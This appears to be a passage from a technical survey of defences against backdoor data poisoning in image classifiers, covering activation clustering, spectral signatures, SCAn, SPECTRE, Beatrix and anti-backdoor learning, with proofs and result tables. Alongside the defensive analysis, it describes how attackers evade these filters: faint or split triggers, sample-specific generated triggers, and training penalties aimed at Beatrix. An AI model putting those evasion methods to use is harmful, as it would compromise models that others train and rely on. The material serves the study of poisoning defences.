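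Tran and colleagues argue that because the trigger alone predicts the target label, training strongly pushes the network to amplify it. By the later layers, a change of three numbers in the input has become a large shift in the activations, shared by all the poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on the class that the poisoned images came from. A backdoored network still has to tell clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should stay near those of other stop signs and away from those of its assigned class. The network does not have to distinguish samples within a class, so natural variation there should matter less. The results with merged digits are consistent with this account. The poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s, which now shared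 a label, were much less clearly separated from one another.

Clean-label attacks can help compare the two explanations because they involve no source class. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested activation clustering on such an attack, which adds a wave pattern to CIFAR-10 images and leaves their labels correct. The filter caught 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 2.6% of the clean ones. Mislabelled content cannot explain that separation, so amplification of the trigger must account for at least part of it.

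Neither account guarantees that the groups will separate at the layer the defender chooses. *FLARE* (2024) found no layer where they consistently separated, and some later attacks deliberately suppress the separation.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replaced clustering with a calculation from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are corrupt. Their filter also handles one label at a time. Let rᵢ be the representation of sample *i*, and r̄ the average representation of its class. The filter subtracts r̄ from every rᵢ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then computes the matrix's top right singular vector *v*, which is the direction, of length one, along which the centred representations vary most. Each sample gets the score

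τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender has to supply an upper bound *B* on the number of poisoned samples. The filter removes the 1.5*B* highest-scoring samples from each class, and the defender trains a new network on what remains.

Suppose 95 clean samples lie at 0 along *v* and 5 poisoned samples lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean sample scores 0.25 and each poisoned sample scores 90.25. The smaller group gets the higher scores because the average is closer to the larger group.

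The choice of direction matters. When Tran and colleagues projected the representations onto a random direction, or measured the length of each vector, the values for clean and poisoned images overlapped too much to separate them reliably.

### How far apart the groups must be

Real samples spread out around their group's average, so the top direction will pick out the poisoned samples only if the distance between the groups is large compared with that spread. Tran and colleagues proved a lemma that gives a sufficient distance.

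Let μ_D be the mean of the clean representations in a class and μ_W the mean of the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and suppose that neither group has a variance greater than σ² in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If it holds, there is a threshold *t* such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie farther than *t* from the overall mean along *v*, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie closer than *t* to that mean along *v*.

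The proof has two parts. The first shows that *v* points roughly from one group to the other. Write Δ for the difference between the means. Along any direction *u* of length one, the variance of the mixed class is the variance within the groups, which is at most σ², plus a contribution from the gap between them:

variance along u ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)²

In the direction of Δ itself, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since *v* is the direction with the most variance, it must have at least this much, so

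σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

Under the lemma's condition, σ² is small enough that this implies (v · Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖². The means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along *v*.

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than *k* standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from that group's mean. Two groups whose means are at least twice that distance apart can overlap only in these tails. When ε is small, the overall mean lies near the clean group, so distance from the overall mean identifies the poisoned group.

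If 5% of a class is poisoned, the squared distance between the means must be at least 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the means must be about 11σ apart. At 1%, the squared distance must be at least 600σ², or a distance of about 24.5σ. Rarer poison requires a larger distance because it contributes less to the overall variance.

Even then, the guarantee is loose. At a 5% poisoning rate, it allows the filter to miss just under 5% of the poisoned samples and flag just under 5% of the clean ones. Because there are 19 times as many clean samples as poisoned ones, about half of the samples beyond the threshold *t* could be clean. In the worst case, the number of samples beyond *t* is nearly twice the number poisoned, which is more than the 1.5*B* that the filter removes.

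The condition is also stricter than necessary in practice, because Chebyshev's inequality has to cover distributions with much heavier tails than most real data. Tran and colleagues' measurements from two of their attacks allow a rough comparison. If each attack used 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, the lemma requires a distance of 8.1σ. The measured distances, taking σ from the clean images, were about 4σ for aeroplanes labelled as birds and 5.6σ for cars labelled as cats, yet the filter worked on both attacks.

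### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used a ResNet, a standard image classifier, and triggers that were a single pixel, an X or an L in a random colour and position. Tran and colleagues added the trigger to 250 or 500 images from one class, relabelled them as the target class and mixed them with that class's 5,000 images. The last column of the table gives the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data assigns to the target class, which is the lowest share that any filter can be expected to achieve.

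| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplanes as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
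| Ships as frogs | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horses as deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horses as deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Tran and colleagues ran 18 such attacks at both sizes, for a total of 36 runs. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and just over 93%, about the same as before.

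Most of the larger misses came from attacks that had only partly succeeded. The filter missed 57 poisoned images when the backdoor worked 74% of the time, and almost none when it worked more than 95% of the time. This fits the amplification account, since a trigger that the network has learned poorly should shift the representations less. The leftover images in these runs were too few to create the backdoor again, which limits the harm.

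Like Chen and colleagues, Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class, merging cats and dogs into "pets". When they labelled triggered cars as pets, the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled triggered pets as "automobile", at most six poisoned images were left.

Tran and colleagues used the representation from the second-to-last block of the network because doing so removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender could not have chosen the layer this way, because they would not know which images were poisoned. Tran and colleagues add that many of the later layers worked, so the choice probably affected the exact counts more than the overall result.

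### The cost of guessing the number of poisoned samples

Spectral signatures needs the bound *B* but no clean images. Tran and colleagues use the same symbol for this bound and for the number of images they added, so they appear to have given the filter the exact count in their experiments.

The filter also doesn't test whether a class is poisoned, so it removes the same number of samples from each one. With ten classes and a bound of 250 poisoned samples per class, it discards 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total. If the attacker has poisoned only one class, at most 250 of the discarded images are poisoned, so the filter's precision is at most 6.7%. All 3,750 are clean if the attacker hasn't poisoned any class.

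Setting the bound too low is worse. An attacker who adds 500 images to a class when the defender expects 250 will have at least 125 left after filtering, which can be enough for a backdoor. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that 125 images with a one-pixel trigger produced an attack success rate of 63% on CIFAR-10.

Later researchers have often avoided the question by discarding a fixed share of the samples. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) removes the top 15% of each class. It reports that this was the best of the existing defences on CIFAR-10 when several attackers had poisoned the data at once, but that it failed on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

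*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* measured what both filters do to data that contain no poison.

| Dataset and filter | Clean images flagged | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spectral signatures | 15.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, activation clustering | 3.5% | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| GTSRB, spectral signatures | 39.1% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
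| GTSRB, activation clustering | 7.1% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Activation clustering discarded far fewer CIFAR-10 images than spectral signatures but reduced accuracy almost as much. This is probably because it removes whole clusters, which contain particular kinds of image within a class, while spectral signatures removes images from across the class.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) gives more direct evidence of this in a re-test. Tamang used a version of activation clustering that flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, three of five training runs produced no false alarms, but the other two produced 1,731 and 1,499, which Tamang doesn't explain. Each number would fit a single clean class of 5,000 images splitting unevenly, with about 35% or 30% of the images in the smaller cluster.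 Chen and colleagues also saw clean classes split 30 to 70.

### Too few poisoned samples, or too many

Spectral signatures works only if the poison determines the top direction. Hayase and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a one-pixel trigger to images of trucks and labelling them as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the filter cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter had removed clean deer and left the poison in place.

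They explain the failure by the natural variation in the class. If clean images vary more in some other direction than the class varies in the direction of the poison, *v* aligns with the clean variation instead. The margin can be narrow, as Tran and colleagues' measurements for aeroplanes labelled as birds show. With 500 poisoned images, the gap between the groups adds about 384 to the variance in its direction, while the greatest variance among clean birds in any direction is about 285. In the attack with 250 poisoned images, which left 57 of them behind, the gap would add only about 210 if it stayed the same size. The clean birds' own variation along the gap would add to that, so the variances in the two directions would be nearly equal.

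The two papers' results for 250 images still conflict, since the filter removed most or all of them in each of Tran and colleagues' attacks. The attacks and training runs differ, and small differences could change the outcome when the variance along the two directions is nearly equal.

Hayase and colleagues also tested a form of clustering, which failed even with 500 poisoned images. But they removed a fixed number of samples at random from the chosen cluster, whereas Chen and colleagues remove the whole cluster, so this result is only weak evidence about the original method.

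A faint trigger can defeat both filters even when many samples are poisoned. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes an attack that slightly brightened one pixel in each of 1,000 aeroplane images labelled as birds, which made up a sixth of the target class. Spectral signatures caught between 44% and 67% of them at a threshold that also discarded half of all clean images, barely better than chance. Activation clustering caught between 62% and 85%, but only after the experimenters had specified which class and which cluster to remove, and it still discarded at least a third of the clean bird images. Both filters performed well on the more visible triggers that Tran and colleagues had used.

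Too much poison in one class causes a different problem. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of CIFAR-10 with a white square, always with the same target class. At 10%, the target class contains 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones.

| Poison rate, whole set | Poison rate, target class | Poison caught by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
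| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The last column is needed because Tamang ranks the scores within each class before comparing them across classes. The most extreme images of a clean class then rank as high as the poisoned ones, so even a filter that ordered the target class perfectly could not reach 1. Relative to that limit, spectral signatures did well at the two lower rates but very poorly at the highest, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

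Clustering probably failed there because of the 35% limit. If 2-means splits the class into its clean and poisoned halves, neither is small enough to flag. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but an explanation follows from the scoring formula. In the earlier example, with 95 clean samples at 0 and five poisoned ones at 10, the average was 0.5. With 50 of each, the average is 5 and every sample scores 25, so the scores no longer separate poisoned samples from clean ones, even though the two groups are as far apart as before and *v* still points from one to the other.

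## Statistical filters for source-specific backdoors, 2019 to 2022

Source-specific backdoors have triggers that work only on images from certain classes, so the model has to combine the trigger with the ordinary features of the source class. These backdoors got past both SentiNet and STRIP. Tang and colleagues planted them in networks trained on the GTSRB traffic signs. In one network, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the source class but only 4.7% of images from other classes. When the researchers plotted the target class along its two main directions of variation, the poisoned images overlapped with the clean ones. With an ordinary backdoor, the same kind of plot showed two groups.

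This removes much of the signal that the first detectors relied on. Three later methods use finer statistics to recover it. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for source-specific backdoors, and Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for poison that a class's natural variation hides. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses triggers that differ from one image to the next. Of the three, only SCAn was tested on a source-specific backdoor.

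### SCAn: testing for one group or two

Activation clustering looks at each class in isolation, so it can't tell whether a class is spread out because of poison or because its images naturally vary. SCAn, short for "statistical contamination analyser", first learns from clean data what natural variation looks like. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + ε

Here μₜ is the identity of class *t*, shared by all its samples, and ε is the individual sample's variation. In face recognition, the identity is the features of one person's face, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that ε follows the same normal distribution in every class, because different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways.

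A poisoned class breaks this pattern because it has two identities, μ₁ for its clean samples and μ₂ for its poisoned ones. To find them, the defender needs the covariance matrix of the variation, S_ε, which records how far samples normally spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. SCAn estimates it from clean images by expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden quantities. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

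1. Using the current estimates of S_ε and of S_μ, the covariance of the identities, calculate the most likely identity of each class. The variation of each sample is what remains after subtracting that identity.
2. Recalculate S_μ from the identities and S_ε from the variations, then return to the first step.

If representations had only one dimension, the first step would set the identity of a class with *m* samples to

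μ = r̄ × mS_μ / (mS_μ + S_ε)

where r̄ is the class average. With many samples the fraction is close to 1, so the identity is nearly the average.

SCAn then splits each class of the training set into two groups. It starts from a random split, estimates the two identities, moves each sample to the group with the nearer identity, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This is much like 2-means in activation clustering, except that SCAn measures distance relative to S_ε, so a gap counts for more in directions where clean samples vary little.

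The next step is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well one group and two groups explain the class. Tang and colleagues define the statistic as twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, which simplifies to

Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μ_c)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μ_c)]

The sum is over the samples in the class, and μ_c is the identity of the group containing the sample. Each term is therefore how much a sample's squared distance from its centre shrinks when the class has two centres instead of one.

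Ma and colleagues showed that if the groups are correct, the expected value of this sum is

J = (n₁n₂/N) × D²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, N is their total and D is the distance between the identities, measured relative to S_ε. If a class has 900 clean and 100 poisoned samples and D is 2, J is 90 × 4 = 360. With 990 clean and 10 poisoned samples it is only about 40. SCAn's signal therefore weakens as poison becomes rarer, as it does for spectral signatures.

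Two centres always fit at least as well as one, even in a clean class, so a positive J proves nothing. SCAn looks for classes whose J is unusual compared with the rest:

J*ₜ = |Jₜ − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the classes' distances from the median J. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Tang and colleagues standardise J first, but this cancels out in the formula. Suppose five classes have J values of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 400. The median is 105 and the MAD is 5, so the last class scores 295/7.41, or about 40, and the first scores about 2. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if it scores above e², which is about 7.4.

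### What SCAn achieved and what it needs

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on up to 1,376 backdoored networks for GTSRB and 320 for CIFAR-10. The table shows each method's false positive rate when it catches 95% of the poison. Activation clustering flags whole classes, SentiNet and STRIP flag single images, and SCAn can do either.

| Method | GTSRB, ordinary backdoor | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
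|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (classes) | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn (classes) | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SentiNet (images) | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP (images) | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn (images) | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

Tang and colleagues argue that source-specific backdoors also defeat spectral signatures, but they don't publish the results.

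The image rates for SCAn come from a run-time version, which adds each incoming image to its class and repeats the test. It flags the image if the class looks poisoned and the image falls in the group with fewer known clean images. Tang and colleagues estimate that this version needs about 50 triggered images before it works reliably. A defender with the whole training set could discard the suspicious group from each flagged class without waiting for images to arrive. Tang and colleagues did not test this by retraining, so their results do not show how many poisoned training samples would remain.

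SCAn needs clean reference data to estimate S_ε. The main experiments used clean sets 10% the size of the full dataset, and the comparison in the table used 1,000 clean images. Tang and colleagues also tried sets of 1% and smaller, and 0.3% was still enough against a single source-specific backdoor in GTSRB. SCAn also kept working when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

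SCAn needs more clean data when the attacker targets several classes. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss poisoned classes once there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. Detecting an attack on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes required a clean set of 18%. If more than half of the classes are poisoned, the outlier rule has no sound basis, because the median class is itself poisoned. But such an attack is easier to notice in other ways. When Tang and colleagues targeted more than half of the classes in ImageNet, the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

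The assumption that all classes vary in the same way is only approximately true. In a large face dataset, classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person had higher J* scores than other clean classes, though still well below those of the poisoned classes. Classes in an object dataset could differ more. A "dog" class with many breeds, for example, may vary in ways that a class of nearly identical road signs doesn't.

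### SPECTRE: poison in a low-variance direction

SPECTRE also measures distance relative to natural variation, but it needs no clean reference data. It is meant for classes in which variation among the clean samples pulls the top direction used by spectral signatures away from the poison.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the clean samples in a class have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Another 5% of the class is poisoned, with the same spread but shifted up by 6. The variance of the whole class is 100 horizontally, and vertically it is

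1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71

The top principal component is therefore horizontal. Along it, the two groups overlap completely, even though they are six standard deviations apart vertically.

**Whitening** corrects this by rescaling the data so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If Σ is the covariance of the clean samples and μ their mean, each representation becomes

r̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (r − μ)

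In the example, this divides horizontal distances by 10 and leaves vertical ones unchanged. The variance of the whole class is now 1 horizontally and 2.71 vertically, so the top component points towards the poisoned samples.

The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and using the covariance of the whole class instead would remove the extra variance that revealed the poison's direction. It would divide vertical distances by √2.71, or 1.65, leaving the whole class with a variance of exactly 1 in both directions. The poisoned samples would still be about 3.5 units from the centre, which would stand out in two dimensions but not in many. With 100 dimensions, the squared distance of a clean sample from the centre averages about 100 and has a standard deviation of about 14, while the poison's shift adds only 12.

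### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

Hayase and colleagues use an existing method from robust statistics to estimate Σ and μ from the mixture:

1. Pair up the samples, subtract one of each pair from the other and divide by √2. This cancels the mean and preserves the covariance.
2. Calculate the covariance of these differences. Then look for a quadratic function of the coordinates, such as the squared distance along some direction, that varies more than it would in normally distributed data with this covariance.
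3. If there is one, set aside the pairs with the most extreme values and return to the second step. Otherwise, accept the covariance.
4. Whiten the original samples with this covariance and estimate their mean in a similar way, by setting aside extreme samples until no direction has too much variance.

The method works because a small, distant group makes the tails heavier than a normal distribution's. In the example, the poisoned group is centred 5.7 units above the overall mean. In a normal distribution with a variance of 2.71, about one sample in 2,000 would lie at least that far from the mean, but here about one in 40 does.

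The theoretical guarantee for this method requires a number of samples that grows with d²/ε², where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. The representations in Hayase and colleagues' experiments have 4,096 dimensions, so at a poisoned share of 5% the guarantee would require billions of samples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to their top *k* principal components, with *k* at most about 100. Even 20 components would require 160,000 samples if the expression is taken at face value, so the evidence for SPECTRE comes more from its experimental results than from the guarantee.

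### The quantum-entropy score

After whitening, SPECTRE still has to turn each representation into a suspicion score. One option is its squared length, which treats all directions equally. Another is its squared distance along the top component alone, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise from earlier work on outlier detection, the quantum-entropy (QUE) score. The name refers to a mathematical quantity in its derivation, and the score has nothing to do with quantum computers. If Σ̃ is the covariance of the whole class after whitening and *I* is the identity matrix, the covariance that clean data should have, then

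Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

τᵢ = r̃ᵢᵀ Q r̃ᵢ / trace(Q)

‖Σ̃‖ is the greatest variance in any direction. The matrix Q weights each direction according to its excess variance. With α = 4, as in all the main experiments, the direction with the most excess gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for a direction with none. A direction with half as much excess gets e², or about 7. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length (divided by *k*), and a very large α gives the squared distance along the top component.

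The compromise matters because poisoned images can stand out along one direction or several. When 500 images were poisoned with a single pixel, scoring along the top component alone left 118 of them in the data, while the QUE score left none. Scoring by squared length did well on that attack, but it left 22 of 62 poisoned images in a weaker attack, compared with five for the QUE score.

### SPECTRE's results at low poison rates

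Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 15 to 500 poisoned images in one class. Some of their attacks split the trigger. The attacker chooses two or three pixels or wave patterns, puts only one on each poisoned training image, and combines them all at test time. This spreads the poison over several directions and makes each direction harder to find.

The table compares SPECTRE with spectral signatures and with two reduced versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitens with the ordinary covariance of the whole class.

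| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One wave | 250 | 96% | 2 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two waves | 125 | 88% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

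SPECTRE's advantage over spectral signatures is largest when poison is rare. In one clean-label attack, 62 poisoned images, about 1.2% of the target class and 0.12% of the whole set, gave the attack an 86% success rate. SPECTRE removed all 62, while spectral signatures removed none. SPECTRE removed no poison in the attacks with 15 images, but those had barely created a backdoor, with success rates below 2%.

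Most of these experiments used trucks as the source class and deer as the target. When Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE still removed at least 118 of 125 images poisoned with one pixel. When the attacker split the trigger between three pixels, it caught fewer than half of the 125 poisoned images for five of the nine pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, it caught only one, and the attack success rate after retraining was 67%, compared with 53% without a filter. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the poisoned and clean representations had merged before the layer they examined. If so, whitening can't help, because there is little distance between the representations to amplify.

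### What SPECTRE has to know

The defender has to give SPECTRE ε, the poisoned share of the target class. SPECTRE uses ε in the robust estimate and to decide how many samples to discard, which is 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true value, which a real defender wouldn't have. Removing a few more or fewer samples than 1.5 times the true number made little difference, as long as the filter removed at least as many samples as were poisoned. This result doesn't cover a defender whose estimate of ε is far too low.

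SPECTRE estimates two other quantities itself, including *k*. To choose *k*, it runs the whole filter for each candidate value, discards the suspects, whitens all the samples with the covariance of those that remain and calculates the average QUE score. It picks the *k* with the highest average, because the poison should stand out strongly if the filter has removed the right samples. No fixed value worked for every attack. With *k* = 20, the filter removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, while the automatic choice removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

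To find the target class, SPECTRE repeats this search for every class and again takes the highest average. It identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Because it filters only one class, SPECTRE discards a tenth as many samples on CIFAR-10 as spectral signatures does for the same expected amount of poison. But the search always returns exactly one class, even if the attacker has poisoned several or none.

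Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later gave this kind of filter a theoretical justification. They assume that clean and poisoned representations are both normally distributed, and that the poisoned group is more tightly packed than the clean one in every direction. Let ρ be the distance between the means after whitening with the true clean covariance. If there are enough samples, and

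ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

where ξ is a bound below 1 on the poisoned group's variance after whitening, the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times εᵐ, with a probability of at least 90%. The exponent *m* can be any whole number, but a higher one requires a larger constant *c*.

This condition is much weaker than the one in the lemma behind spectral signatures, where the required distance grows with 1/√ε. If the poisoned share falls from 5% to 1%, the distance required by the lemma more than doubles, while the distance required by the new condition grows by at most about a quarter. The theorem also measures distance relative to the clean variation in the direction of the poison, whereas the lemma uses the largest variance in any direction.

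Wang and colleagues found that SPECTRE was not enough for federated learning, in which many users train a shared model over many rounds without handing over their data. Some malicious contributions got past the filter, and their effect accumulated. When 15% of users were malicious, a network trained for 1,200 rounds on handwritten characters gave the attacker's label 99% of the time.

### Beatrix: correlations between features

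SCAn and SPECTRE both look for a distance between the average representations of clean and poisoned images. Attacks with sample-specific triggers can make that distance small. In these attacks, a second neural network generates a different trigger for each image, and one image's trigger usually doesn't work on another. Ma and colleagues found that the two sets of representations overlapped heavily under such an attack. They also found that about 60% of the features failed a test for normality, although both methods assume that features are normally distributed.

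Their method, Beatrix, looks at which features occur together in a convolutional layer. Let *v* be a matrix with one row per feature map and one column per position. Its Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

The Gram matrix entry for two feature maps is the product of their values at each position, summed over all positions. If both maps have the values (1, 0, 1, 0), the entry is 2. If the second map is (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, because the two features never appear in the same place. The second map's average is 0.5 in both cases, so a method that uses only averages would miss the change.

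Beatrix also calculates Gram matrices of higher order,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

by raising each activation to the power *p*, multiplying as before and taking the *p*-th root of each entry. Higher powers give more influence to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues found that detection stopped improving after the fourth order. They join the entries of all the matrices into one long vector, using each pair of maps only once. A layer with 512 maps would give 131,328 entries per order.

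For each entry and each class, Beatrix finds the median and the MAD over the clean reference images. The normal range extends 10 MADs on either side of the median. An entry inside the range contributes nothing to the deviation score. An entry above the range contributes its distance from the upper limit divided by that limit, and an entry below contributes its distance from the lower limit divided by that limit. If the median is 20 and the MAD is 1, the range is 10 to 30, so a value of 25 contributes 0 and a value of 45 contributes (45 − 30)/30 = 0.5. The deviation score is the average over all entries. The defender sets the threshold by scoring clean images not used to calculate the ranges, and might choose the value that 95% of these images' scores fall below.

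### Results on sample-specific triggers

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix mainly as a run-time detector, on sets in which half the images contained a trigger. The first two pairs of columns below come from an attack that trains its trigger generator together with the victim model. The last pair comes from an attack that uses a pre-trained generator to hide a short message in each image. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision they report.

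| Method | GTSRB, caught | GTSRB, clean flagged | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, clean flagged | ImageNet subset, caught | ImageNet subset, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 23.0% | 32% | 20.9% | 27% | 17.5% | 24% |
| SCAn | 83.3% | 38% | 28.6% | 45% | 45.8% | 12% |
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 98.5% | 1.0% |

SentiNet caught nothing in any of these tests. Beatrix is clearly the best of the four, but at these rates, if 1% of the training images were poisoned, its precision would be about 83% on GTSRB, 50% on the ImageNet subset and only 17% on CIFAR-10.

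The ImageNet result is the most relevant to filtering. An attacker who can only plant training samples cannot train a trigger generator together with the victim's model, but could use one trained in advance.

Beatrix can also detect poisoned classes. It splits each class into low-scoring and high-scoring samples, measures how much the two distributions differ without assuming they are normal, and applies the same outlier rule as SCAn. Across 43 GTSRB networks, each with a different target class and backdoored using generated triggers, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 poisoned classes and wrongly flagged about six of the 1,806 clean ones. SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged about 41, while activation clustering found 32 but wrongly flagged around 500.

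Ma and colleagues tested how much of Beatrix's performance came from not assuming a normal distribution. When they replaced the medians and median absolute deviations with means and variances, Beatrix found half of the poisoned classes in CIFAR-10 instead of all ten. When they kept the medians but compared the groups as SCAn does, it found only one.

The method needs clean reference data. The main experiments used 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of its training set. Eight per class were enough to identify the poisoned class. The method still worked when up to five of the 30 were poisoned, partly because it uses medians, which a few extreme values barely change.

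Beatrix is less reliable when an attacker controls the training process and knows about the defence. Ma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty that pushed the Gram matrices of poisoned images towards those of clean ones. With a moderate penalty, Beatrix caught 51.7% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, down from 87.2% with a very light penalty. The attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by only about three percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced detection to 14% but cut accuracy on clean images to 69.5%, which the model's owner would probably notice.

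## Signals from the course of training, 2021 to 2023

Every filter from activation clustering to SPECTRE examines a network after ordinary training has finished. Whether the poisoned samples stand out by then depends largely on the attack. But a defender who holds the dataset also controls the training, and three methods from 2021 to 2023 use that control to expose poisoned samples. Anti-backdoor learning changes the loss so that the samples a network learns fastest become easy to pick out. Confusion training and ASSET each train a network only to respond differently to poisoned and clean samples, and that network would be useless as a classifier.

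### Anti-backdoor learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean images during training. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones over the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

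Li and colleagues reason that a clean dataset contains both easy and hard images, and a network needs many epochs to fit the hard ones. A trigger gives every poisoned image the same easy clue. They argue that attackers can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works badly or needs many more poisoned samples.

Easy clean images reach a low loss early in training, as poisoned ones do, so a filter that discards the lowest-loss samples also removes many clean images. With a *BadNets* patch as the trigger, only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% of CIFAR-10 images after 20 epochs were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking images at random.

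Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss to stop clean samples from getting that low. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on a sample and γ is a floor, training minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

When the loss is above the floor, the sign is 1 and training proceeds as usual. When the loss is below the floor, the sign is −1 and the next training step raises the loss. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so the reversal starts once the network gives a sample's label a probability above about 0.61. The loss on clean samples then stays near the floor, while the loss on poisoned samples supposedly drops too fast for the reversed steps to keep it there. This explanation is incomplete, since the reversed steps apply to poisoned samples as well. Still, the floor raised the share of poisoned images among the lowest-loss 1% to 100% on all three datasets tested, from 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 21% on a 12-class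 subset of ImageNet.

The full procedure takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the floor.
2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train for 60 epochs on the whole dataset with the ordinary loss, to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%, in very small steps.

Step 4, unlearning, trains the network to misclassify the isolated samples. Because those samples all link the trigger to the same class, 500 of them can be enough to break the link, even though another 4,500 poisoned images remain in the training data.

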